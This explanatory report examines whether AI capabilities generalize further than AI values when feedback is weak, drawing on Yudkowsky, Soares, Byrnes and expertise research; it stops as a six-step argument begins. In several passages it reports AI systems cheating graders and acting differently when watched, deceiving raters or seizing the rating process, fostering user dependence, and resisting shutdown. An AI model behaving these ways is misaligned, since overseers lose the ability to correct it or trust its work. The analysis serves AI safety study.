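# Whether weak feedback lets AI capabilities drift as freely as AI values

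## The dispute and the terms it uses

In the debate about risks from artificial intelligence (AI), the asymmetry claim is that reality corrects an AI system's errors of capability but not its errors of value. A system that miscalculates the load on a bridge will see the bridge fail and can learn from the failure. A system that pursues the wrong goal and achieves it gets no such correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the claim its best-known wording in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), and concluded that AI systems will keep their skill in new situations but not their good behaviour. Critics reply that results correct skill only where they come quickly and clearly, and that much of what people fear from advanced AI involves areas where they don't, such as long-range strategy, frontier science, social judgement and rare decisions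 with very high stakes. If feedback in those areas is as weak as it is for values, then skill there should drift as freely as values do, and the claim loses much of its force. A third group argues that values get better feedback than capabilities, because people find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it.

### Capability, values, convergence and drift

Capability here means how well a system can bring about a given result, whatever it is. Values are what a system tends to aim at when it has a choice. A program that designs molecules to block an enzyme could use the same skill to design a poison, and the two uses would differ only in aim. A system whose choices consistently lean one way has values in this sense, whether or not it has anything like desires.

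Writers on the dispute more often speak of alignment, the match between a system's values and the values its developers meant it to have. They also discuss how far a property "generalizes", meaning how well it holds up in situations unlike those in training. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, reviews the argument between people who think capabilities generalize farther than alignment and people who think alignment generalizes farther. "Sharp left turn" is a term from Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, for a predicted moment when an AI system's capability leaps ahead and its good behaviour fails to follow.

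Convergence and drift describe how several systems compare with one another. If ten laboratories each train a system on different data and the systems end up with the same answers or skills, they have converged. If the systems end up apart because nothing corrects them, they have drifted. Some differences are harmless, as when two chess programs favour different but equally sound openings. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, because all ten systems might settle on the same wrong one, perhaps after learning from the same mistaken books. Anyone who checks only whether the systems agree will mistake this shared error for success.

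### Five ways feedback can fail

Feedback is any signal a learner gets about how good its output was, whether from the world, a program or a person. It can be sparse, delayed, noisy, biased or unverifiable, and fixing one of these faults often doesn't help with another.

In this report, feedback is sparse when the learner gets few trials. A doctor who sees a rare disease twice in a career has sparse feedback on how to treat it, even if each result is clear. Specialists in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward, use the word differently. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a sparse reward is one that is zero almost everywhere and rarely spikes, so a learner can have sparse rewards even with millions of attempts.

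Feedback is delayed when the result comes late. Delay makes learning harder because the learner makes other choices in the meantime and then has to work out which of them mattered. One standard test is the key-to-door task, in which a program must pick up a key early to open a door much later. Many learning methods give most of the credit to the latest actions, so they tend to strengthen the steps next to the door, whether or not those steps helped. *SpikeCredit* (2026), a proposed training method for delayed feedback, starts from the same problem, that a single final result fits many accounts of which step was useful. A long-horizon task is one whose success nobody can judge until many steps, or a long time, have passed.

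Feedback is noisy when outcomes depend more on luck than on skill. Chen, Jeong and Rigolizzo (2026), in *Learning in a noisy world*, distinguish lucky successes, in which a poor strategy does well, from unlucky failures, in which a good strategy does badly. Luck averages out over enough trials, but that can take many. Suppose an adviser's recommendations work out 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After *n* independent recommendations, chance alone typically moves the success rate by about 0.5/√*n*, so the adviser needs about 400 of them before the 5-point edge is twice the typical chance error. Someone who makes only ten such recommendations in a career can't tell from them whether the edge is real. Noise and sparse feedback therefore make each other worse. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), argue that the quality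 of an intuitive judgement depends on both the predictability of the environment, which they call its validity, and the person's opportunity to learn its regularities.

Feedback is biased when the learner's own action changes the outcome or hides it. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives the example of a personnel manager who selects staff by a test. The manager never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed. If the successful candidates also get excellent mentors, their good work will seem to confirm the test, whether or not the test predicts performance. Hogarth and colleagues class both cases as "wicked" environments, where experience teaches wrong lessons or none, unlike "kind" environments, where it teaches the right ones. A larger sample may not help this manager, because the new data would be biased in the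 same way.

Feedback is unverifiable when nobody can tell whether the answer was right. Feedback on a forecast of next year's inflation is only delayed, because the forecast can be checked once the year is over. Waiting will not show whether a rich country owes more to its own poor or to poorer foreigners. Feedback on some factual questions is also unverifiable, especially questions about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

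### Four tasks to compare

This report uses four tasks as examples: choosing a chess move, writing a patch (a small change that repairs software), picking a drug candidate (a compound a company thinks worth testing in patients), and deciding what a government should do in a nuclear crisis.

| Task | Sparse? | Delayed? | Noisy? | Biased? | Unverifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess move | No: a program can play itself millions of times | Until the end of the game | Slightly: a weak opponent may let a bad move pass | Hardly: the program can go back and try the other move | No: the rules settle who won |
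| Software patch | No: tests run in seconds and repeat freely | Not for tests; years for upkeep | Slightly | Somewhat: faults outside the tests stay hidden | Only for questions of good design |
| Drug candidate | Yes: few compounds reach patients | Years | Yes: patients improve or worsen for other reasons | Yes: a compound dropped early never shows what it would have done | Not for compounds that reach a large trial |
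| Nuclear crisis | Extremely: a handful of cases since 1945 | Days for the immediate result, decades for the rest | Yes: accidents and misread signals | Yes: one choice rules out sight of the others | Largely |

Each row averages over parts that differ a good deal. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form a machine can run, flags many errors immediately, and *Kind and Wicked* (2024), a developer's blog post, counts computer science as a kind environment for reasons like this. But a patch can pass every test and still make the software harder to maintain, which may not become clear until years later. A laboratory can find out within days whether a compound binds to its target, but finding out whether it helps patients takes much longer. Even in a nuclear crisis, officials can check a missile's range, though they cannot check in the same way whether to threaten, wait or concede.

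The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 illustrates the last row. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over air strikes, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and no war followed. The blockade could have been a wise choice or a reckless one that happened to work, and a single crisis is not enough to tell which. Nobody saw what air strikes would have led to. If the blockade had led to nuclear war, the lesson would have been clear, but it would have come too late to help most of the people affected.

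### How a language model gets feedback

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its training begins with pretraining, in which it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for 0.01. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty. Judged by the five faults above, this feedback is excellent, because it is immediate and plentiful and leaves no doubt about which token came next. But it measures agreement with what people wrote, so a model that reads a thousand histories of the Cuban missile crisis gets precise feedback on what historians say about Kennedy's choice and none on whether the choice was right.

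Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model writes an answer, the answer receives a score, and the training software makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment that added a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning for capabilities. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report, reports that gains in capability increasingly come from this later refinement, or post-training.

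The score can come from people, who usually pick the better of two answers. Because people are slow, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human ratings, then use it to score far more answers than people could read. Either way, the score measures what raters approve of, which matches what is right only as far as raters can tell what is right.

Developers can also have a general language model score answers against a rubric, a written list of things a good answer should do. In an example from OpenAI, a user writing about turmeric and Crohn's disease asks whether a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier is real. Under the rubric, a good answer clearly retracts the claim and avoids invented citations. A grader can check for the retraction but has no way to check whether turmeric works.

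Researchers call reward based on automatic checks "verifiable reward." A unit test runs code and checks whether it behaves as specified, a proof checker such as Lean confirms that a formal proof is correct, and for many mathematical problems a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. Byrnes points out that external checks of this quality exist for chess, video games, formal mathematics and particular programming problems, but not for macroeconomics, military strategy, law or running a business. Developers train models on tasks they can check and hope the skills carry over to other tasks.

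The four tasks therefore differ greatly in how well answers can be checked. Chess and the patch have automatic checks. The drug candidate has some, from laboratory tests and past trials, but new results are slow and expensive to obtain. For the nuclear crisis there are texts, raters and graders, but nearly all their guidance on the decision itself comes directly or indirectly from human opinion.

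### The positions and what divides them

Suppose two companies separately train two able AI systems and then ask both for advice in a nuclear crisis. If the asymmetry claim is right, the systems should analyse the crisis with similar skill, because both face the same world and good methods for finding things out work in every part of it. Their aims could still differ widely. If skill drifts wherever feedback is weak, the systems may share an aim and still give contradictory advice, because neither received a signal that its strategy was bad. If values get the better feedback, both systems will be sure that people do not want a nuclear war but much less sure how to prevent one.

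Both sides agree about tasks with clear results, such as chess and code checked by unit tests. They disagree about what can replace results where they are missing. One candidate is what Byrnes calls discernment, the ability to judge an idea by its coherence and plausibility without new outside evidence. He points out that human mathematicians built modern mathematics without proof checkers. Another is transfer, where skill learned on one kind of task improves performance on another. Human writing, simulation and competition among many systems are other candidates. If any of these works well enough, weak feedback on strategy does limited harm to strategic skill, and capabilities still drift less freely than values.

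The claim is also comparative, so its defenders only have to show that reality corrects strategic skill better than it corrects values, even if it corrects skill poorly. Critics who deny the asymmetry have to show that reality corrects both about equally poorly in the areas that matter for risk. Critics who argue only that the asymmetry is smaller than claimed have less to prove.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as feedback on values. Human ratings do cover conduct, since a model that gives a cruel answer gets a low score. A defender of the asymmetry claim can answer that the low score teaches the model what raters punish, which may differ from good values when the model faces choices no rater saw. Byrnes traces part of the dispute to assumptions about supervision. Many optimists picture people who stay involved at nearly every step and can say what they want each time a discovery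 opens up new options. Pessimists picture systems that make one discovery after another on their own, and so face choices that nobody rated or foresaw.

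## The case that reality corrects capabilities but not values

Defenders of the asymmetry claim usually combine several arguments, based on what happens to false beliefs, what training rewards, how a capable system repairs its own mistakes, and human evolution. These arguments depend on different amounts of feedback, so the objection about weak feedback hurts some much more than others.

### False beliefs lead to failed predictions

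Yudkowsky starts from the idea that some questions have one right answer, or a small group of right answers, whoever asks them, such as what the world is like and which actions will bring about a given result. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes in *AGI Ruin*. In pretraining, for example, a language model that has learned the wrong melting point for iron gives the right figure too low a probability when it appears in a textbook, which raises the model's penalty. Training then changes the internal numbers that caused the error. A faulty way of forming beliefs worsens predictions on many subjects, so one repair lowers the penalty on all of them.

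On this argument, reality does not correct aims the way it corrects capabilities. Yudkowsky describes what a system wants by a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the system wants them. There are endless possible utility functions, and many are stable, meaning that a system that thought hard about its aims would still endorse them. An engineer who wants a bridge to stand and a saboteur who wants it to fall use the same equations for load, and neither makes a false prediction because of what they want.

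Training data alone doesn't separate beliefs from aims this cleanly, because it can leave both undetermined. If telling the truth and pleasing the user call for the same answer in every training example, a model that aims at truth and a model that aims to please get identical scores, and training can't favour either. Likewise, two theories of metal fatigue may agree about every bridge in the data. When the theories disagree about a new bridge, an engineer who relies on the wrong one will see its prediction fail. But when the truth would displease a user in a new conversation, the model that aims to please can still succeed in pleasing, so it gets no sign of error. The argument therefore depends on what happens in new situations after training, and on whether the system can see what its actions lead to.

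### General skill lowers almost any loss

Training reduces a number called the loss, but developers seldom know exactly what lowers it. Labels contain errors, software has bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered. Models generally still gain skill despite such mistakes. If a team means to train a model on weather records but loads the Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model will be poor at reciting weather data but will still have learned a great deal. If a video game turns out much harder than intended because the model can send only one token per frame, the model may still get better at keeping track of long sequences of events. Even cheating on a well-built test takes cleverness, so a model that cheats still gains some skill.

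The same mistakes do more damage to values. Suppose developers want a model with a humanlike concern for others, but train it on ten million calculus problems. A model that sometimes stops to wonder whether this is a good use of its time will score slightly worse than a single-minded one, so training favours the single-minded one. Raters who prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones cause a similar problem. In both cases, the model with the aims the developers wanted doesn't have the lowest loss, so further training pushes away from those aims.

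Yudkowsky adds that raters' mistakes follow patterns, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove them. A model that predicts ratings accurately will predict the mistakes too. He also points out that a high rating doesn't prove good conduct, because a system could get one by deceiving the raters or by taking control of the rating process.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares compares good capabilities to an "attractor well", a hollow that things roll into from many starting points. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, and he thinks a simple logical structure underlies them, as the laws of arithmetic underlie sums about apples. But the well leaves the system's goal as a free parameter.

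A trough gives a rough picture of this. A ball released on its side rolls to the bottom, but if the trough is level from end to end, the ball can come to rest anywhere along it. Let position across the trough stand for skill, *s*, position along it for aims, *a*, and height for the loss, *L*(*s*, *a*). The loss falls steeply towards good values of *s*, while ∂*L*/∂*a* is close to zero, so systems that start in different places end up with the same skill and different aims. In the calculus example, the trough slopes gently down, away from the aims the developers wanted.

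### How a capable system repairs itself

A system that already reasons well can find and fix many of its own faults without help from its trainers. Suppose that, by chance, most of the logarithm problems in a model's training data had answers beginning with 2. The model learns a proper method for logarithms, because it has to get the other digits right, but it also learns to expect a 2 at the front. Later, while designing a suspension bridge, it needs the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.70. Its habit produces 2.70, the logarithm of 500, so one of the loads comes out ten times too small. The model may notice the mistake when the figure conflicts with another calculation, when code that relies on it fails, or when the simulated bridge collapses in a storm. It can then trace the fault, redo the calculation and ignore its hunch about the first digit, and it has a reason to do so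 whatever it wants the bridge for.

Now suppose developers train another model to be kind, but the raters score flattery slightly too high. The model ends up wanting to do things that seem kind and also wanting to make people depend on it. Later it notices the second desire in its own behaviour. That desire hasn't made it fail at anything it is trying to do, so it has no failure to learn from. It might decide to drop the desire, drop the kindness, or merge the two into a new trait, depending on what it already wants.

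A model might also want to have the values its developers intended, which would give it a reason to correct itself. But the developers would first have to instil that wish through the same imperfect training, and make it strong enough to outweigh the model's other wishes.

### The analogy with human evolution

Defenders of the claim cite human evolution as an example. Natural selection shaped our ancestors by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on through its own offspring and its relatives. It gave them brains that could cope with life in small bands and appetites for food and sex that led to descendants. People later used those brains to land on the Moon, and Soares points out that this didn't take generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering. People also invented contraception, and few feel any need to bring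 their desires back into line with reproduction.

People treat skills that no longer fit their circumstances differently from values that no longer fit. A surge of adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but hinders someone taking a maths test, so pupils who want to pass learn to calm themselves. Soares similarly says that clever people are eager for more accurate beliefs but have no wish to give up enjoying good meals and eat only to the extent that it helps them reproduce.

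Yudkowsky draws two further lessons from the case. First, selection by an exact and simple criterion did not make people pursue that criterion, so training on an exact loss may not produce a system that pursues low loss. Second, good behaviour at an early stage would have given an observer little evidence of what was coming. He puts farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and says that people's desires still served reproduction well then. Contraception came later, in a quick burst of new technology.

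Soares applies this to an imaginary company called OpenMind, whose staff train AI systems in video games and other simulations. The systems pursue goals that the staff describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff also train them out of assuming that bad situations are unlikely. Then one system's abilities increase sharply. Soares expects the lesson against wishful thinking to hold, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. He expects the lesson about accepting removal to fail, because a system that has been shut down can't pursue its goal. He also denies that correct answers to moral questions are much evidence against his view. In the terms used here, describing what people approve of is a capability, and a system can have it without aiming at what people approve of.

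People disagree about how much evolution can prove. It is a single case, although Yudkowsky replies that it is the only case in which an optimizing process has produced general intelligence. Soares accepts that human developers, who can foresee trouble and change the training, have a better chance than natural selection did. Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, and the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge reject the conclusion drawn from it. Soares also admits that most of the advance evidence he expects is already available, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. That makes his prediction hard to test on current systems.

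The Moon landing shows that a general reasoner can enter a new field and learn from the feedback that field offers, but it is weak evidence about fields that offer almost none. Engineers had no feedback on rocketry from natural selection, but they got plenty from testing. Engines failed on test stands and rockets blew up without crews aboard long before anyone flew to the Moon. The officials who handled the Cuban missile crisis had the same kind of brain as the rocket engineers, but they could not test their decisions beforehand.

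### The strong and weak versions of the claim

The defenders' arguments support two claims. The strong claim is that every field corrects the mistakes made in it, so a system will become skilled at strategy because bad strategy fails. The weak claim is that good feedback in some fields is enough to build a general reasoner, whose skill carries over to fields with little feedback.

Yudkowsky's remark about wrong predictions is easiest to read as the strong version, but other parts of his argument need only the weak one. He holds that complicated thinking machines work because of a fairly simple core, which is why general intelligence exists at all and minds aren't just collections of separate tricks. He also notes that any method for driving red cars will work for blue ones. *AGI Ruin* argues that the systems he fears must be able to carry skills over to new tasks. A million failed attempts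 at building nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules) would be too expensive, so a system that builds it must have learned how on cheaper tasks. Soares likewise expects an AI system to manage its most skilled feats without explicit training for them. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) defines general intelligence as whatever allows human brains to do astrophysics and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, even though evolution never selected for either.

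A simple formula separates the two versions:

skill in a field ≈ *t* × *G* + *F*

Here *G* is general reasoning ability, *t* is how much of it carries over to the field, and *F* is the skill gained from the field's own feedback. The formula is a simplification, since a better reasoner will also learn more from the same feedback. In chess *F* is so large that *t* hardly matters, but in a nuclear crisis *F* is close to zero, so nearly everything depends on *t*. The strong version requires *F* to be large in every field, and the missile crisis is a counterexample. The weak version requires *t* to be large where *F* is small. Weak feedback on strategy lowers *F* but doesn't change *t*, so a critic of the weak version has to argue separately that general reasoning ability carries over badly to strategy.

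The strong version fails in cases unlike the logarithm example, where the model could repair its habit because it could see that something had gone wrong. Suppose the chance pattern in its training data had instead been that rivals back down when threatened. A government that followed its advice in a nuclear crisis would learn as little from the result as Kennedy's did from the blockade. The model can still check its rule for consistency and may notice that the rule clashes with past cases in which threats led to war. That check removes incoherent strategies but leaves several coherent ones, much as reflection on aims leaves several coherent sets of aims. One of the remaining strategies would work better than the others, but nobody can learn which until the difference has effects they can observe.

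Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent system could learn from much less evidence than people need. If so, a handful of cases might be enough feedback. In theory, each bit of new information can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so twenty bits could single out one hypothesis among about a million (2²⁰). But noisy outcomes carry far less than one bit each. For the adviser whose recommendations work out 55% of the time when guessing would give 50%, a success multiplies the odds that the edge is real by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and a failure multiplies them by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. On average each recommendation adds 0.55 × log₂ 1.1 + 0.45 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.007 bits, so it takes about 140 recommendations to double the odds. Greater intelligence doesn't change that figure, because the successes and failures contain no more information.

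A good reasoner can do better only by using other evidence, such as why each recommendation succeeded or failed. Byrnes makes a similar point about science, where some researchers have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. The more successful researchers used hunches and theories to decide which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But this argument supports the weak version, since it relies on reasoning ability that people bring to a field from outside.

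Current AI systems offer a little evidence that the carry-over is incomplete. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual work and writing. This evidence counts only slightly against a high *t*, because it is one observer's impression and a model that doesn't try may still have the ability.

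The weak version also depends on good values not spreading from a few examples the way reasoning skill does. Yudkowsky says there is no simple core of alignment comparable to the core of general intelligence, but recent experiments have made this less certain. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code and found that it became immoral in general, recommending theft and violence to users who wanted money. Some safety researchers, including Yudkowsky, speculated that this was good news, since a few good examples might spread just as widely. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, the company's AI model, on the worst training tasks they could find, and it learned to cheat. The cheating spread to other graded tasks, but elsewhere the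 model behaved no worse than the ordinary version unless the researchers made it look as though a grader was present. So values can spread widely or stay within one kind of task. The sycophancy example supports the part of the asymmetry claim that says distorted values don't correct themselves, and neither result suggests otherwise.

Yudkowsky states his conclusion conditionally: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Evidence that today's models carry little skill from coding to strategy therefore doesn't refute him, because the condition may not yet hold. For the same reason, he can't use the claim to show that today's models are good strategists. The condition might also hold in some fields but not others. If general skill carries over well to engineering and badly to strategy, the two companies' systems would agree on how to intercept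 a missile but disagree on whether to threaten, wait or concede, even if both aimed to avoid a war.

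## The case that skill drifts too where feedback is weak

If general skill carries over well to some fields and badly to others, critics of the asymmetry claim need a way to tell the two groups apart. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people since the 1950s, and find that some professionals become very skilled with long experience while others do little better than beginners. Much of the difference comes from the feedback their work provides, and critics expect the same unevenness in AI systems.

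### When experience produces skill

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often intuition fails, while Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was very good. They wrote *Conditions for intuitive expertise* to explore this disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Both accept that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer. On this view, professionals can develop reliable intuition only if their environment contains valid cues, meaning signs reliably linked to what happens next, and they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

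Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because infected infants show early signs and a nurse sees many infants and soon learns which ones were ill. Researchers found that some nurses could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first the nurses couldn't explain how. By asking about particular cases, the researchers identified a set of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

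Kahneman's own early work did not meet these conditions. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training with field tests and an interview, and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt that he had insight into the candidates. He called this the illusion of validity. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, partly because it often depends on the information's coherence rather than its quality. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that discernment can replace results, since discernment also involves judging ideas by their coherence.

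### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever before other doctors could see it. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues before making his predictions, and the predictions kept coming true. But he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid, so each new case made him look more skilled.

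Hogarth and colleagues explain failures like this by distinguishing the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they have learned. People learn the right lessons when the two settings match or differ only by chance, but can be misled when they differ systematically. In the physician's case, his own actions produced the outcomes he was predicting. In other cases the world changes without the learner noticing, as when a local university lowers its admission standards and an employer keeps trusting a test that worked on earlier graduates. People may also drop an option after one bad result and never find out that it was bad luck.

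More patients would only have made the physician surer of his method. An AI system could be misled in the same way. Suppose it advises a company that a product is failing, the company stops advertising it, and sales collapse. The collapse would seem to confirm the advice even if the product had been sound.

Success in training may be weak evidence of skill in later use when the two settings differ. A chess program trains on the same game it will later play, but a language model that learns from coding problems with unit tests and then advises a government is using its skill in a setting that has little in common with the one where it was corrected.

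A setting can be poor for learning even when the subject is well understood. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay on business expertise, quotes Hogarth's description of emergency-room physicians, who treat patients, send them on and rarely learn what became of them. Valid signs of illness exist, so these physicians would have a better chance to learn if the hospital told them the outcomes.

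### Which professions become skilled

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) reviewed evidence on experienced professionals and found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The professions that did well tend to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice and good feedback, and their experts often judge things that stay the same during the examination. The paper suggests that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about expertise because some studied fields such as physics and others studied the prediction of human behaviour.

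The two lists support critics more on social judgement than on frontier science, since physicists, astronomers and mathematicians all appear on the favourable list. Those professions may still include tasks with poor feedback, such as choosing a research problem that will lead to important results in twenty years.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. It implies that there is no single answer to whether an AI system is good at finding drugs. The system might be very good at predicting whether a compound will bind to its target and bad at predicting whether it will help patients.

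Kahneman was especially interested in how uneven feedback makes experts overconfident. Financial professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts often get good feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term ones is late, rare and ambiguous. Their success with the short-term tasks makes them confident in the long-term ones. People who watch an AI system do excellent work on tasks they can check could likewise become overconfident in its strategic advice.

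### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, for outcomes including academic success and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information available to the clinicians but were more accurate in almost every study. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65.

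An experiment Lewis Goldberg published in 1970 shows one reason skill can drift where feedback is weak. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Unlike the clinicians, the formulas gave the same evidence the same weight every time.

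Kahneman and Klein attribute the clinicians' poor performance to weak, uncertain cues, which people find hard to detect and to use consistently. A computer program can do both more easily, so critics can't assume that AI systems will perform as badly as clinicians where cues are weak. But the formulas were often wrong too, and they needed a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and conditions that stay much the same. Loan applications meet these requirements, because banks know which past borrowers defaulted, but a nuclear crisis meets almost none of them.

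### What political experts could foresee

Tests of long-range strategic judgement are rare, because researchers may have to wait years for the answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran one and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions. *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, explains that the experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

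The average expert did slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and slightly worse than a rule that assumed recent trends would continue. Neither years of experience nor working in their own field made the experts more accurate. Tetlock says in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events the experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. By contrast, *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that when weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Those forecasters find out within a day whether they were right.

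The study also contains something close to drift. Tetlock's "hedgehogs" were experts who explained most events by one big idea. Many of them defended their failed forecasts by saying that long-term trends would prove them right. But as Collins points out, the hedgehogs held opposing ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about those trends. Years of watching the same events had not brought their views together.

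These experts did eventually get feedback, but they resisted it. They described failed forecasts as near misses, and many remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had. After a surprise, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by only about 19% of the amount that probability theory required. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called "foxes", changed theirs by about 59%, and their forecasts were somewhat more accurate.

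The experts still did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock avoided questions experts would find too easy, and so left out the matters on which they had reached a solid consensus. That makes the results a fair test of judgement on disputed questions but a poor guide to how much experts know overall. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argues in *Judging Judgment* that nobody should have expected better, because expertise means knowing many facts, not having a reliable way to turn them into predictions. He says that certain forecasting models can do this and have beaten the experts, though he builds such models himself.

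### How many decisions it takes to show skill

Weak feedback can hide skill even from someone who keeps perfect records. Suppose a government wants to know whether a strategist who is right 55% of the time is any better than a coin toss. A typical statistical test would allow a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and would aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent decisions it needs is

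*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the success rate of a coin toss, 0.50, and *p*₁ is the strategist's, 0.55. The values *z*₁ = 1.96 and *z*₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. Then

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.4975)² / 0.05² ≈ 783

A test with only 400 decisions would miss a 5-point edge about half the time, because at that size the edge is just twice the typical chance error. Raising the chance of detection to 80% requires nearly twice as many decisions.

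The table compares a strategist who makes ten such decisions a year with a program that tests a new version of itself against an old one in ten-second games that cannot end in a draw.

| True success rate | Decisions or games needed | At ten decisions a year | At ten seconds a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 78 years | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 60% | 194 | 19 years | 32 minutes |
| 70% | 47 | 5 years | 8 minutes |

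The strategist's position is worse than the table shows, because real decisions are rarely independent. If all ten decisions in a year depend on one belief about a rival's intentions, the year is closer to one test than to ten. But the calculation also leaves out anything the strategist learns from seeing why a decision failed.

### Unpredictable fields and uncorrected fields

Experienced people can lack skill for two different reasons. Some fields are unpredictable, so the available cues don't indicate what will happen and nobody can become skilled. Other fields have cues that make skill possible, but people rarely find out whether they used them well. Larrick and Feiler treat predictability and feedback as separate limits on expertise.

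People can get good feedback and still not improve, because some outcomes are hard to predict. Coin tossing gives instant, clear and unlimited feedback, but nobody gets better at calling the result. Traders also soon see how a share price changes, but the change is hard to predict because the price already reflects most of what the public knows. Professional American football teams judge college players far better than a novice would, but no team picks consistently better than the others because all of them have invested in that skill. Emergency medicine has the opposite problem, because patients show valid signs of illness but doctors hear little about how they fared.

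Unpredictable fields and uncorrected fields affect the asymmetry claim differently. In an unpredictable field, two AI systems might give contradictory advice, but neither system's advice would be better. Weak feedback takes no skill away from them, because there was none to gain, though the same limit would also hold back a superintelligent strategist. To show that skill drifts, critics need uncorrected fields, where some strategies are better than others but nothing steers a system towards the better ones.

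Political experts' poor forecasts seem to reflect both unpredictable events and a failure to use the available cues. Kahneman and Klein think the experts' consistent failure shows that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They point out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao could each have been born a girl, which would have changed history in ways nobody can specify. But in Tetlock's study, formal statistical models beat every group of human forecasters, and simple extrapolation beat the average expert, so there were valid cues that the experts had failed to use. Later forecasting tournaments also found that people can improve.

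The boundary also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Gardner and Tetlock compare politics with the weather, which meteorologists can forecast for a few days but hardly at all beyond a week. More knowledge and computing power may extend that limit, but they expect there will always be one. A field that people can't predict could therefore be predictable for a system with better tools, and lack only the feedback to correct the system's errors.

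Kahneman and Klein also give critics some support by grouping warfare with poker, as activities in which outcomes are uncertain but the best moves reliably improve the chance of success. If they are right, military strategy is an uncorrected field, because a general may fight in only a few wars, while a poker player can learn from thousands of hands. But when every known method in a field has failed, nobody can tell from the failures alone whether the field is unpredictable or uncorrected.

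### The argument applied to AI

With these pieces, a critic can build an argument in six steps:

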